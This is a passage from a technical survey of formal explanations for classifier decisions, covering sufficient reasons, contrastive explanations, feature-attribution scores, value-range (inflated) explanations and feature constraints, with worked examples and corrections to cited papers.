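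Sometimes the lists of sufficient reasons and contrastive explanations are both long, but the formula for the complete reason is short. Suppose an image has sixty lit pixels in two halves, each with ten groups of three. Class 1 requires at least one lit pixel in every group of the first half and at least one fully lit group in the second. The decision has 590,490 sufficient reasons and 59,059 contrastive explanations, but its complete reason can be written with sixty literals.

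A contrastive explanation also doesn't specify which new values would change the decision. In one of Darwiche and Ji's examples, an applicant is rejected with a medium grade average and a failed essay, among other things. The set {grade average, essay} is a contrastive explanation. Passing the essay and raising the average to high would get the applicant admitted, but passing the essay and lowering the average would not.

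### Scores for single features

A score gives each feature one number and drops the information about which features belong together. Audemard and colleagues define the *explanatory importance* of a feature as the share of sufficient reasons that contain it. Yu and colleagues call the same number *formal feature attribution*, or FFA:

> FFA(i) = (number of reasons containing i) / (number of reasons).

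Yu and colleagues also define a length-weighted version. A feature gets 1/k from each reason of k features that contains it and 0 from each reason that doesn't, and its score is the average of these values over all the reasons. This is the probability of picking that feature by drawing a reason at random and then a feature at random from that reason.

Biradar, Izza and colleagues (2023), in *Axiomatic Aggregations of Abductive Explanations*, adapted three more scores, two of them from the theory of voting power. In that theory, a minimal winning coalition is a group of voters that can win but can't afford to lose any member, which makes it the counterpart of a sufficient reason. The scores are:

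- The *Holler-Packel index* is the number of reasons that contain the feature.
- The *Deegan-Packel index* adds up 1/(length of the reason) over the reasons that contain the feature.
- The *responsibility index* is 1/(length of the shortest reason that contains the feature), or 0 if there is none.

For a single decision, the Holler-Packel index ranks the features in the same order as FFA, and the Deegan-Packel index ranks them in the same order as the length-weighted version. The two indices differ from these scores only in that they don't divide by the number of reasons.

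The table gives these scores for the orchid and for the variant of the ten-group example in which an extra pixel s determines the decision by itself. The last row gives the share of contrastive explanations that contain the feature, a score that Audemard and colleagues also define.

| Score | Orchid, feature 1 | Orchid, feature 2 or 3 | Orchid, feature 4 | Pixel s | Any other pixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
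| FFA | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/59,050 | about 1/3 |
| Length-weighted FFA | 1/4 | 1/6 | 5/12 | 1/59,050 | about 1/30 |
| Holler-Packel | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 19,683 |
| Deegan-Packel | 1/2 | 1/3 | 5/6 | 1 | 1,968.3 |
| Responsibility | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/10 |
| Share of contrastive explanations | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1 | 1/10 |

The first four scores rank s last, although s guarantees the class by itself. Weighting reasons by length makes little difference because each ordinary pixel is in 19,683 ten-pixel reasons, each of which adds a tenth of a point to the pixel's score.

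The score of s also depends on redundancy elsewhere in the image. If each group had one pixel instead of three, there would be two reasons, {s} and the set of the other ten pixels, and s would have an FFA of 1/2. Adding two spare pixels to each group lowers its FFA to 1/59,050, although s is as decisive as before.

Responsibility ranks s first, but on the orchid it gives features 1 and 4 the same score, even though only feature 4 is necessary. The share of contrastive explanations also ranks s first, because a feature that is sufficient alone belongs to every contrastive explanation. On the orchid, however, it ranks feature 1 above feature 4.

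FFA measures the fraction of reasons that contain a feature. A score of 1 means the feature is necessary, and 0 means it is irrelevant. Values in between depend heavily on how many ways the other features can combine. The length-weighted version measures the feature's average share of a reason. The Holler-Packel and Deegan-Packel indices are totals, so they aren't comparable between decisions with different numbers of reasons. Responsibility is based on the size of the smallest reason that contains the feature.

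Very different decisions can have the same scores. In the original ten-group example, each of the thirty pixels has an FFA of 1/3, a length-weighted score of 1/30 and a responsibility of 1/10. Suppose instead that the pixels form three blocks of ten and class 1 requires at least one fully lit block. The all-lit image then has three reasons instead of 59,049, but every pixel has the same three scores as before.

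### The axioms behind the scores

Biradar and colleagues show that each of their three indices is the only index that satisfies a certain list of properties. All three satisfy *symmetry*, which means that renumbering the features doesn't change their scores, and *null feature*, which means that irrelevant features score 0.

The Holler-Packel and Deegan-Packel indices also satisfy *minimal monotonicity*, which means that if every reason containing a feature for one decision is also a reason for a second decision, the feature's score for the second decision must be at least as high. The two indices differ only in what the scores must add up to. Holler-Packel is the only possible index if the total is the combined length of all the reasons, and Deegan-Packel is the only one if the total is the number of reasons.

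We therefore can't use the theorems to choose between the two, because the choice of total already determines which one we get. It isn't obvious why an explanation should have either total.

Responsibility needs other axioms. A feature's score must not fall if the shortest reason containing it gets shorter or stays the same length. A feature must score 1 if the only reason containing it is the feature by itself. If several relevant features are merged into one, the merged feature's score must not exceed the sum of their scores, and it must equal that sum if together they form the shortest reason containing each of them. On the orchid, merging features 1 and 4 gives a feature that is sufficient alone, so its responsibility is 1, the sum of the two original scores of 1/2.

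Biradar and colleagues also prove that no score can satisfy symmetry, null feature and minimal monotonicity if the scores must always add up to 1. Two small classifiers are enough to show this. The first assigns class 1 when feature 1 is on, and the second when feature 1 or feature 2 is on. Both features are on in the instance. Under the first classifier, feature 2 is irrelevant and scores 0, so feature 1 must score 1. Under the second, feature 1 is in the same reasons as before, so it must score 1 again. By symmetry, feature 2 also scores 1, and the total is 2.

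The length-weighted FFA adds up to 1, so it must break one of these axioms. It breaks monotonicity, because feature 1's score falls from 1 to 1/2 when feature 2 becomes an alternative. Its ordinary FFA score falls in the same way. The scores of Yu and colleagues match the indices of Biradar and colleagues only in how they rank features within one decision, although Biradar and colleagues describe the correspondence as exact.

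The opening example in Biradar and colleagues' paper also counts against one of their indices. A lender accepts anyone who has a credit score above 700, has more than 50,000 in the bank, or is over 20 and wants the loan for education. An applicant who meets all these conditions has three reasons: {credit score}, {bank balance} and {age, purpose}. They argue that the credit score is more relevant than age because it is sufficient alone. But the Holler-Packel index gives all four features a score of 1, while the other two indices give age and purpose 1/2 each.

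### Why exact scores are hard to compute

In their follow-up paper, Yu and colleagues state that computing FFA is #P-hard even when all the contrastive explanations are already known and each has only two features. If we draw the features as points and each contrastive explanation as a line between its two points, the sufficient reasons are the *minimal vertex covers*, which are sets of points that touch every line and from which no point can be dropped. Counting minimal vertex covers is known to be #P-hard, so it is enough to show that a fast method for computing FFA could be used to count them quickly.

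We can find the number of minimal covers, N, from a single FFA by adding a new point u to the drawing and joining it to every existing point. Each old minimal cover plus u is a minimal cover of the new drawing. The only other one is the set of all the old points, because without u, every old point is needed to cover the new lines. So u is in N of the N + 1 minimal covers, and its FFA is N/(N + 1). For three points in a row, a–b–c, the old minimal covers are {b} and {a,c}, and the new ones are {u,b}, {u,a,c} and {a,b,c}. The FFA of u is 2/3, so N is 2.

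Yu and colleagues' published proof uses two copies of the drawing and requires two scores, but it contains a counting mistake. It omits covers in which the linking point is needed only for the lines between the copies. If the linking point is an end point of a–b–c, the proof gives two covers that contain it, but there are four. The theorem is still true, since the simpler construction proves it.

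Despite this worst case, exact scores are practical for many decision trees. Audemard and colleagues compute each feature's score by reusing the circuit that counts the reasons and counting only those that contain the feature. The median time for the count and the scores together was a second or less on most datasets. For the digit image with 19,115,685 reasons, they show the scores as a heat map in which stronger colours mark the pixels found in more reasons.

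### Approximate scores compared with LIME and SHAP

For boosted trees, Yu and colleagues estimate FFA from the reasons the enumeration algorithm has found so far. In their first paper, they compare these estimates with SHAP and with LIME, which fits a simple linear model to a classifier's outputs near the instance. For images reduced to 100 pixels, they could compute the exact FFA. The error for an image is the sum over all pixels of the difference from the exact score, and each row of the table shows the average error over fifteen images.

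| Images | LIME | SHAP | FFA estimate after 10 seconds | FFA estimate after 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits 1 and 3 | 11.50 | 10.07 | 5.74 | 2.67 |
| Digits 1 and 7 | 12.64 | 8.28 | 4.16 | 1.01 |
| Chest X-rays | 17.32 | 17.90 | 5.37 | 1.64 |

LIME and SHAP took less than a second per image. On eleven tabular datasets, their rankings had little relation to the exact ranking. The rank correlations ranged from −0.39 to 0.27, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

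These results show that LIME and SHAP are poor estimates of FFA, but neither was designed to estimate it. Calling the differences "errors" assumes that FFA is the right measure of importance, as Yu and colleagues acknowledge in their conclusion. By this standard, a method that ranked pixel s first in the extra-pixel variant would be wrong. For full-size images of 784 pixels, Yu and colleagues estimated FFA itself by running the same algorithm for two hours, which probably favoured the algorithm's shorter runs.

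An estimate also depends on how the program finds its reasons. In the extra-pixel variant, deletion in a random order returns {s} about 59 per cent of the time. Averaging over many such runs would give s a score of about 0.59 and every other pixel about 0.14, which reverses the exact ranking. Yu and colleagues leave open whether their estimates converge quickly in general.

Biradar and colleagues tested their scores on classifiers designed to make LIME and SHAP give misleading explanations. These classifiers use only race when an input looks like real data, and harmless made-up features when it doesn't. LIME and SHAP test the classifier on many unrealistic inputs, so their explanations mostly reflect the harmless behaviour. On a dataset of criminal defendants, with two made-up features, LIME never ranked race first. The Holler-Packel and Deegan-Packel indices ranked it first in 84.5 per cent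 of cases, and responsibility in 92.1 per cent. But responsibility also ranked each made-up feature first, often tied with race, in about 60 per cent of cases, compared with 16 per cent for the other two indices.

### A maze example from 2026

In 2026, Cuartas Granada and colleagues applied FFA to finite automata, treating each position in a word as a feature. In one example, the word is a path of thirteen moves through a maze, and the automaton rejects it because the path doesn't reach the exit properly. The rejection has eight sufficient reasons: {13}, {8,9}, {8,10}, {8,11}, {9,11}, {10,11}, {7,11} and {11,12}.

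Move 11 is in five of the eight reasons, so it has the highest FFA, 0.625, and the paper calls it the most important. Move 13 has an FFA of 0.125, tied for the lowest of the seven moves that appear in any reason, but it is the only move that guarantees rejection by itself, because no thirteen-move path ending with that step is accepted. It has the same role as pixel s and would rank first by responsibility.

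The contrastive explanations are more useful to the traveller. There are only three: {8,11,13}, {9,10,11,13} and {7,8,9,10,12,13}. All three contain move 13, so any repair that keeps the path's length must change that move. Move 11 can stay the same, since the third set doesn't include it.

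## What do value ranges add?

A sufficient reason fixes each of its features at the instance's exact value. That is the only option for an on/off pixel, but it makes a reason very narrow when the feature is a number. If a lender reports the reason {income} to an applicant who earns 41,250 a year, the guarantee covers only people who earn exactly 41,250. *Delivering Inflated Explanations* (Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues, 2023) replaces each exact value with a range or set of values that still guarantees the decision.

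An *inflated explanation* consists of a sufficient reason S and, for each feature j in S, a set Eⱼ of allowed values that includes the instance's own value. It has to meet this condition:

> for every input x: if xⱼ is in Eⱼ for each feature j in S, then κ(x) = c.

Each Eⱼ must also be as large as possible, meaning that adding any value to it would break the guarantee. For ordered features, such as income, Eⱼ is an interval.

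### Widening one feature at a time

The algorithm starts from a sufficient reason, which deletion can supply, and goes through its features in some order. What it does with a feature depends on the kind of values:

- If the values have no order, like colours, the program adds each other value in turn and asks the checker whether the guarantee still holds. If it doesn't, the program takes that value out again.
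- If the values are ordered, the program first asks whether the feature can go all the way to the top of its domain. If it can't, the program raises the upper limit by a small step δ until the guarantee fails, and then goes back one step. It finds the lower limit in the same way.

Binary search can replace the small steps, since a range that fails still fails when widened. As in deletion, one pass through the features is enough, because a value that failed early can't pass once the other features' ranges are wider.

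Izza and colleagues give an example with two unordered features, age group and car colour. A classifier rates drivers as an accident risk if they are young adults or seniors and their car is red, blue, green or black. It rates everyone else as no risk. For a young adult with a red car, the only sufficient reason is {age group, colour}, which covers one of the 18 possible combinations. Widening it to "young adult or senior" and "red, blue, green or black" covers all eight combinations that the classifier rates as a risk.

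Ordered features are easier to handle in tree models. The program can split each feature's range at the model's thresholds, as Darwiche and Ji do for the complete reason, and treat the intervals the same way it treats colours. It then needs no step size, and the limits it finds are exact.

### A student's grade

Another example from the same paper is a classifier that turns four marks, each from 0 to 10, into a grade. The score is the larger of two numbers:

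> 0.3 × quiz + 0.6 × exam + 0.1 × homework, and the project mark.

A score of 9 or more earns an A, and a score from 7 up to 9 earns a B. A student gets 5 on the quiz, 10 on the exam, 5 on the homework and 8 on the project. The weighted sum and the project mark are both 8, so the grade is B.

The only sufficient reason is {quiz, project}. With those two marks fixed, full marks in the exam and homework would raise the weighted sum to only 8.5, and the project mark keeps the score from falling below 8. Both features are necessary, because a 10 in either one alone would earn an A.

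The exact limits follow from the worst case for each mark:

- **Quiz, upper limit.** The exam and homework could both be 10, so 0.3 × quiz + 7 must stay below 9. The quiz mark must be below 6⅔.
- **Quiz, lower limit.** The project mark secures the B by itself, so the quiz mark can fall to 0.
- **Project, upper limit.** The mark must stay below 9.
- **Project, lower limit.** The other three marks could now all be 0, so the project mark must be at least 7.

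With steps of 0.2, the algorithm stops at 0 to 6.6 for the quiz and 7 to 8.8 for the project. Widening the project first gives the same limits. The paper describes the example inconsistently, and the arithmetic doesn't support three of its statements: one passage starts the quiz range at 3.4, another adds the exam to the reason, and a third says that a different deletion order would give a different reason.

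If all marks are whole numbers, the original reason covers one of the 121 combinations of quiz and project marks. The widened version covers 14 of them (quiz 0 to 6, project 7 or 8).

This student's marks can fall outside these limits without changing the grade. With a 7 in the quiz and the other marks unchanged, the weighted sum is 8.6 and the grade is still B. The range stops before 7 because it also has to hold for students with better homework. This student would also keep the B without a project, thanks to the exam, but the explanation has to hold for any exam mark.

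### The number of reasons does not fall

Adding value ranges does not change the feature sets. Izza and colleagues state this as their first proposition, for both sufficient reasons and contrastive explanations. It follows from the definition, because an inflated explanation must use the features of a sufficient reason, and the algorithm can start from any sufficient reason. If redundant evidence gives a decision a million sufficient reasons, there are still a million feature sets to choose from after ranges are added.

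Value ranges add nothing for on/off features. A pixel can only be lit or dark, so if a reason could allow both values, it would not have needed to include that pixel. Each of the 59,049 reasons in the ten-group example therefore has exactly one inflated version, which is the reason itself.

When features have more than two values, using ranges can increase the number of possible explanations. Suppose the class is 1 when x + y is at most 10, both features run from 0 to 10, and the instance is (3,3). The only sufficient reason is {x,y}, but the ranges depend on which feature the program widens first. If it widens x first, while y is still 3, x can range from 0 to 7, which then limits y to 0 to 3. If it widens y first, the two ranges are swapped.

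Any two upper limits that add up to 10 give an inflated explanation, as long as neither is below 3. There are five such explanations if the values are whole numbers and infinitely many if they are real numbers. The one-at-a-time algorithm can return only the two extremes, where one limit is 3 and the other is 7.

The number of inflated explanations grows quickly with more features. In one example, ten features take whole-number values from 0 to 10, all ten equal 3, and the rule is that the total must be at most 36. Freeing any one feature could bring the total to 37, so the only sufficient reason contains all ten. The instance's total is 30, which leaves six points to distribute among the upper limits. There are C(15,6) = 5,005 ways to do this, and each gives a different inflated explanation of the same decision. The algorithm can reach ten of them, each of which gives all six points to one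 feature.

A lender who sets the feature order can decide which requirement seems flexible to the applicant and which seems strict, even when there is only one reason to report.

### General reasons

Ji and Darwiche (2023), in *A New Class of Explanations for Classifiers with Non-Binary Features*, used logic to reach much the same idea. Their *general sufficient reason* is a combination of conditions, such as "blood type A or B", that the instance meets and that together guarantee its class. None of the conditions can be loosened without losing the guarantee, and the features in these conditions must also form an ordinary sufficient reason. For features with finitely many unordered values, a general sufficient reason is the same as an inflated explanation.

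Their example has two classifiers that both judge a patient called Susan to be at risk of a disease. She is over 55 and overweight, and her blood type is A. The ordinary reasons are the same for both classifiers, but the widened ones differ:

| Ordinary reason | Widened, first classifier | Widened, second classifier |
|---|---|---|
| {age, blood type} | 55 or over, type A or B | 55 or over, type A or O |
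| {age, weight} | 55 or over, overweight | 55 or over, normal or overweight |

Someone who saw only the ordinary reasons could not tell the two classifiers apart. The best argument for ranges is probably that each reason then reveals more of the rule behind the decision.

Ji and Darwiche also define a *general reason*, a single formula analogous to the complete reason. An input satisfies this formula if it is in the class and stays there no matter which of its values are replaced with the instance's. A program can build either formula for a decision tree or graph in one pass. The two formulas are equivalent when all features are on/off.

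In *Logic for Explainable AI*, Darwiche (2023) applies this to a classifier with three age bands and four bands of body mass index (BMI). The answer is "yes" for the youngest age band if BMI is in the top band, for the middle age band if BMI is in the top two, and for the oldest if BMI is in the top three. The instance is a person aged 40 or over (the oldest band) with a BMI between 27 and 30 (the third band).

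The only ordinary reason is {age, BMI}, and it has two widened versions. One allows the middle and oldest age bands with a BMI of at least 27. The other requires an age of 40 or over but allows every BMI band except the lowest. Together they cover five of the six band combinations that get a "yes", while the ordinary reason covers one. The sixth combination is the youngest age band with the top BMI band. The general reason leaves it out because a person in that age band would get a "no" with the instance's BMI.

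### Ranges for contrastive explanations

Ranges can also supply the new values that a contrastive explanation leaves out. Susan's contrastive explanations are {age} and {weight, blood type}. There are six ways to change both her weight category and her blood type, and only three of them change the first classifier's decision. Ji and Darwiche's *general necessary reasons* describe those three:

- blood type O, and either underweight or normal weight;
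- normal weight, and blood type AB or O.

Every change that fits either description works. The price is that one contrastive explanation has become two.

Izza and colleagues define inflated contrastive explanations in a similar way, except that the program starts from the whole domain and shrinks it. For the student with the B, the results are a quiz mark of at least 8⅓ or a project mark of at least 9, the tipping points that the ranges in the sufficient reason did not give.

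A version of the hitting-set relationship still holds with ranges. If the contrastive ranges contain only values that change the decision, every inflated reason must share a feature with every inflated contrastive explanation, and their ranges for that feature can't overlap. Otherwise some input would satisfy both and have to belong to two classes. For example, the student's quiz range ends at 6⅔, below 8⅓.

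Izza and colleagues also propose the reverse, rebuilding a reason's ranges from the values that the contrastive explanations leave out. This doesn't work for the student. It would allow any quiz mark below 8⅓ and any project mark below 9, but a student with 5 in the quiz and 0 in everything else gets an F. The contrastive ranges apply when all other marks stay as they are, whereas the sufficient reason allows any exam and homework marks. Ji and Darwiche similarly report that their general necessary reasons, taken together, can be weaker than the general reason.

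### Tests on random forests

Izza and colleagues tested their algorithm on random forests, which classify by a vote among many decision trees. They trained a forest of 100 trees on each of 38 public datasets and explained a sample of decisions from each.

Producing an inflated explanation took 7.11 seconds on average, but the median dataset took about half a second. One dataset of breast cancer prognoses took 144 seconds, more than half the total across all datasets. On three datasets (mofn-3-7-10, threeOf9 and xd6) the program widened nothing, because all their features are on/off.

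In the 2024 version of their paper, Izza and colleagues also report that the ranges multiplied coverage by an average of 5 for a dataset on criminal reoffending, 7 for one on lending, about 900 for one on irises and 5 × 10³⁸ for one on image textures. The texture figure is so large because a reason in that dataset has about 23 features, and widening each feature's interval fifty-fold would increase coverage by about that much. Such a reason can still cover very little after the increase, because narrow intervals on that many features cover almost nothing to begin with.

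### Sharing the room between features

*Generalizing Logic-based Explanations for Machine Learning Classifiers via Optimization* (Rocha Filho, Rocha Neto and Rocha, 2026) addresses both the step size and the greedy treatment of the first feature, for linear models and small neural networks.

Their first method, Onestep, drops the small steps. For each end of a range, it uses an optimisation solver to find the nearest value at which the class could change, and sets the limit just short of that value. It still widens the ranges one feature at a time, so widening the first can leave no room to widen the others.

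Twostep goes through the features twice. In the first pass, each feature takes only a fraction p of the room it could have. In the second pass, each takes whatever is left. For "x + y at most 10" at (3,3), with p at one half, it runs as follows:

1. x could rise to 7, so it takes half the distance and stops at 5.
2. y could now rise to 5, so it stops at 4.
3. In the second pass, x can rise to 6.
4. y has no room left and stays at 4.

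The resulting ranges, x up to 6 and y up to 4, cover 24 per cent of the square of possible inputs. Onestep's ranges, x up to 7 and y up to 3, cover 21 per cent, and the best possible pair, x up to 5 and y up to 5, covers 25 per cent.

For one real iris, Onestep gave sepal width a range of 2.51 to 4.40 cm but could not raise the upper limits of petal length and petal width above the flower's own values, 1.4 and 0.3 cm. Twostep started the sepal width range at 2.84 cm instead, which let it raise those upper limits to 1.73 and 0.38 cm. Its explanation covered 13 of the 150 flowers in the dataset, compared with 8 for Onestep.

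The averages across twelve datasets were mixed. For linear models, the largest gain was on banknotes, where the average explanation covered 51 of 1,372 instances instead of 36. Twostep covered slightly less on one dataset about students' knowledge. For neural networks, the largest gain was 72.6 per cent, on samples of glass, but this was only from 1.46 to 2.52 of 214 instances.

On the ionosphere dataset, which has 34 features, the average explanation covered 1.01 or 1.02 instances under either method, so it almost always applied only to the instance it explained. Rocha Filho and colleagues acknowledge that coverage falls as the number of features grows. They used Onestep as a stand-in for the 2023 algorithm, which they did not run.

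Twostep took up to about two and a half times as long as Onestep, but even its slowest average was about five seconds. Both methods widen a single starting reason, so they can miss a different reason with much better coverage.

### The widest explanation

In *Most General Explanations of Tree Ensembles (Extended Version)*, Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues (2025) search all reasons and ranges at once for the explanation with the greatest coverage. To measure coverage, they take the share of each feature's domain that its range covers, or the share of training examples that fall in the range, and multiply these shares. Free features count as 1. The search works like the one for a shortest reason, except that the solver proposes the widest ranges that include the instance and exclude every counterexample found so far. It stops when the checker finds no counterexample within the proposed ranges,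 because no wider ranges can work.

For the condition "x + y at most 10" at the point (3,3), this search ends with an upper limit of 5 for both x and y. In the worst case, the number of rounds grows exponentially with both the number of features and the number of intervals per feature.

The experiments used twelve datasets with numerical features and 25 decisions from each. The table shows some of the results for random forests.

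| Dataset | Coverage, one feature at a time | Coverage, widest | Time, one at a time | Time, widest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bupa (liver disorders) | 0.39% | 4.20% | 0.15 s | 13 s |
| wine | 1.51% | 3.49% | 0.27 s | 196 s |
| thyroid disease | 2.59% | 8.94% | 0.41 s | 2.2 s |
| appendicitis | 5.30% | 18.44% | 0.16 s | 97 s |
| iris | 9.65% | 9.85% | 0.20 s | 0.6 s |
| banknotes | 11.84% | 24.11% | 0.12 s | 21 s |
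| car | 52.42% | 53.61% | 0.21 s | 0.1 s |

Average coverage at least doubled on six of the twelve datasets and hardly changed on iris and car. For one decision, it grew by a factor of more than 6,000. An integer-programming solver finished every search within the 15-minute limit, while a MaxSAT solver given the same formulation ran out of time on 20 of the 25 wine decisions.

The search never checks that the features of the winning explanation form a sufficient reason, and the paper does not discuss this side effect. Suppose a lender sorts incomes into ten bands and grants a loan to everyone in the top band, and to people with savings in every band except the lowest. For an applicant in the top band who has savings, the only sufficient reason is {income}. Its range can't extend below the top band, because the lender refuses someone in the ninth band without savings, so it covers 10 per cent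 of possible applicants. The ranges "any band but the lowest, with savings" cover 45 per cent, so the search would return them. By the paper's definition they are not an inflated explanation, because savings are superfluous once the income is fixed. They may still be more useful, since they describe the rule that applies to most successful applicants.

Several explanations can tie for widest. In the example with ten features and a limit of 36, the widest explanations raise six of the upper limits to 4 and leave the other four at 3. There are 210 ways to choose the six, so 210 explanations tie. In the ten-group example, every reason covers one image in 1,024, so all 59,049 reasons tie.

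The coverage measure also treats features as independent, so it counts impossible combinations of values as much as possible ones. For example, a range of heights and a range of ages can together include many two-year-olds who are 1.80 metres tall.

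## What if some input features imply others?

Suppose a classifier assigns class 1 to patients who take drug A and don't take drug B, and doctors never prescribe the two together. For a patient on drug A, the only sufficient reason contains both features, because someone taking both drugs would get class 0. But no patient takes both, so in practice "takes drug A" is enough. Gorji and Rubin (2021), in *Sufficient reasons for classifier decisions in the presence of constraints*, use two such drugs to argue that a reason shouldn't repeat what we already know about the inputs.

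### Checking only possible inputs

A *constraint* is a rule about which inputs are possible. Under a constraint, a set S of features is sufficient when

> for every possible input x: if xᵢ = vᵢ for each feature i in S, then κ(x) = c.

The definition of a sufficient reason is otherwise unchanged, and programs that find ordinary sufficient reasons can also find these. Gorji and Rubin prove that it is enough to treat every impossible input as belonging to the instance's class.

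Every ordinary reason contains a reason under the constraint. A set of features that guarantees the class for all inputs also guarantees it for the inputs that satisfy the constraint, and the constraint may let us delete more features from the set. So adding the constraint never makes the shortest reason longer.

The number of reasons can go down or up. *Fairness of Classifiers in the Presence of Constraints between Features* (Cooper and Bousdira, 2026) gives an example in which people must provide a medical certificate if they are on sick leave and are either women or employed. An employed woman on sick leave has two ordinary reasons, {woman, sick leave} and {employed, sick leave}. But only employed people can be on sick leave, so {sick leave} is enough and becomes the only reason.

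*Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues, 2022) gives an example of the opposite effect. The class is 1 when at least two of three features are on. In the instance, features 1 and 2 are on and feature 3 is off, so the only ordinary reason is {1,2}. With the added constraint that features 1 and 2 are always on when feature 3 is off, the reasons become {1}, {2} and {3}. The last is strange because feature 3 being off counts against class 1. It guarantees the class only because it implies that the other two features are on.

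### One feature read, seven reasons

Cooper and Amgoud give an extreme example of this with a classifier that outputs feature n and ignores the rest. In the data, feature n is on exactly when at least k of the other n − 1 features are on.

In an example with n = 5 and k = 2, every student who passed the year gets a scholarship. Features 1 to 4 record whether the student passed each of four courses, and feature 5 records whether the student passed the year. Students pass the year if they pass at least two courses. One student has passed all four.

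If every combination of values counts, the only reason for awarding her the scholarship is {5}. If only possible records count, any two passed courses also guarantee it, so there are seven reasons: {5}, {1,2}, {1,3}, {1,4}, {2,3}, {2,4} and {3,4}.

In general there are C(n − 1, k) + 1 reasons. Cooper and Amgoud give the number as C(n, k), which would be 10 here, but the k features can come only from the other n − 1, and {n} is also a reason. With 21 features and k = 10, there are 184,757 reasons for a decision that depends on a single feature.

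Cooper and Amgoud call the extra reasons *superfluous*. They are correct guarantees, but the classifier never uses the courses. Deletion can easily return one of these reasons. If it tries the features in random order, it returns {5} only 40 per cent of the time, because it drops feature 5 if at least two courses are still in the set when it tries that feature.

The constraint makes the contrastive explanations longer. Without it, {5} is the only one. With it, feature 5 can't change unless the student also fails at least three courses, so there are four, each consisting of feature 5 and three courses. Yu and colleagues prove that the hitting-set relationship still holds under constraints.

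Thresholds in decision trees can have the same effect. Suppose a rule requires an income of at least 30,000, and an applicant earns 45,500. If the tree also tests 31,000, 32,000 and so on up to 45,000, passing any of those tests implies passing the 30,000 test. The applicant then has sixteen sufficient reasons instead of one. If the rule sets a minimum for three such columns, the applicant has 16³ = 4,096. Excluding impossible inputs could therefore increase the already huge counts for trees such as those trained on the adult dataset.

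### Keeping the reasons with the widest coverage

Cooper and Amgoud remove the extra reasons by comparing their *coverage*, the set of possible inputs that match a reason. One set of features *subsumes* another if it covers every possible input that the other covers, and *strictly* subsumes it if it also covers at least one more. A *coverage-based explanation* is a sufficient set that no other sufficient set strictly subsumes. Such an explanation can include superfluous features, so Cooper and Amgoud also define a minimal version without them, which is used below.

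The four courses determine feature 5, so there are only sixteen possible student records. The reason {5} covers the eleven records with at least two passes. Each pair of courses covers only four records, all among those eleven. So {5} strictly subsumes all six pairs and is the only coverage-based explanation. The same happens for any n and k, since every sufficient set guarantees that feature n is on.

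In another of Cooper and Amgoud's examples, a classifier assigns class 1 to anyone who is a woman or is pregnant, and only women can be pregnant. A pregnant woman has two reasons, {woman} and {pregnant}. The first covers all women and the second only those who are pregnant, so the coverage test removes {pregnant}. Here the classifier does use the pregnancy feature, and {pregnant} is a reason even without the constraint. They call {pregnant} *redundant* because what holds for all women also holds for pregnant women.

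*Deriving Provably Correct Explanations for Decision Trees* (2024) describes a lender who grants a loan to anyone with an income of at least $40,000, and to anyone with at least $30,000 who has repaid an earlier loan. Alice earns $45,000 and has repaid a loan, so she qualifies under both rules. Both reasons survive because each covers some applicants that the other doesn't.

| Example | Reasons over all inputs | Reasons over possible inputs | After the coverage test |
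|---|---|---|---|
| Scholarship | {5} | {5} and six pairs of courses | {5} |
| Pregnant woman | {woman}, {pregnant} | {woman}, {pregnant} | {woman} |
| At least 2 of 3 | {1,2} | {1}, {2}, {3} | {1}, {2} |
| Alice's loan | {40,000}, {30,000, repaid} | {40,000}, {30,000, repaid} | {40,000}, {30,000, repaid} |

Without constraints, the coverage test removes no reasons, because one set of features can subsume another only if it is a subset of the other, and no reason is a subset of another. All 59,049 reasons in the ten-group example pass the test.

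### The most general reason may not be the shortest

Gorji and Rubin decided against requiring the widest coverage because doing so can eliminate shorter reasons. They trained a decision tree to predict how patients would recover from a head injury. Each category, such as an age band, became its own on/off feature, with the constraint that each patient has exactly one age band.

For one patient, the only ordinary reason was that the patient was in neither age band 6 nor 7 and had a certain motor score and pupil response. With the constraint there were eight reasons, but they had only two different coverages. These were the coverages of the original four-feature reason and of a three-feature reason that replaced the two excluded age bands with "age band 1". The other six reasons probably reworded the motor and pupil conditions, for example by ruling out every other pupil response.

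The three-feature reason is shorter, but it applies to one age band instead of five, so a coverage test would discard it. Gorji and Rubin report both because the choice depends on whether the reader prefers a short reason or a general one.

Their second experiment used finished games of noughts and crosses. On one board, X had won along the top row. The tree's prediction of a win for X had 8 reasons without constraints, 11 when no cell could hold both symbols, and 46 when the players also had to take turns with X going first. No two of the 46 had the same coverage. One of them is only that three particular cells are empty and O holds the bottom right corner, which guarantees the prediction without using any cell in the winning row.

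### What the search costs

To test whether a sufficient set is a coverage-based explanation, a program must rule out every sufficient set with wider coverage. Cooper and Amgoud prove that this problem is complete for a class at the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, meaning that it is at least as hard as every other problem in that class.

Their algorithm starts with all the features and looks for a sufficient set that strictly subsumes the current one. If it finds one, it switches to that set and repeats the search. For the scholarship it might go from all five features to {1,2} and then to {5}. Deletion can't make the second step, because it never puts a feature back.

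The search needs at most n of these harder tests, because the current set implies fewer of the instance's values after each switch. All five features imply five values, {1,2} implies three (features 1, 2 and 5), and {5} implies only its own value. Removing any superfluous features at the end takes up to 2n ordinary solver calls. Cooper and Amgoud leave open the problem of efficiently listing all the coverage-based explanations, with one from each group of equal coverage.

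For decision trees, finding one sufficient reason takes polynomial time without constraints but is NP-hard with arbitrary ones, according to *Deriving Provably Correct Explanations for Decision Trees*. The search still takes polynomial time if a program can quickly work out what the constraints imply, as it can for threshold rules such as "an income of at least 40,000 is also at least 30,000".

Some programs first list all the prime implicants of a classifier and then discard those that don't fit the constraints, which works only for small cases. Liem and Dubslaff (2026), in *Implicit Computation of Filtered Prime Implicants*, store the prime implicants in a decision diagram and filter them there without listing them. But a filter can only remove reasons, so to include those that a constraint creates, the diagram has to start from a rule that already treats impossible inputs as members of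 the class.

Comparing coverage only within a sample of inputs takes less computation. With m sampled inputs and n features, Cooper and Amgoud's method takes time at most proportional to m²n². However, like other sample-based reasons, these explanations can fail outside the sample, and explanations for different classes can conflict.

In one of their examples, the class is 1 if features 1 and 2 are both on or features 3 and 4 are both on. None of the six inputs in the sample has feature 1 on and feature 2 off, so {1} passes as a reason for the instance with all four features on, even though an input with only feature 1 on gets class 0. The coverage test doesn't rule out {1}, because no explanation valid in the sample has wider coverage.

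### Ties and protected features

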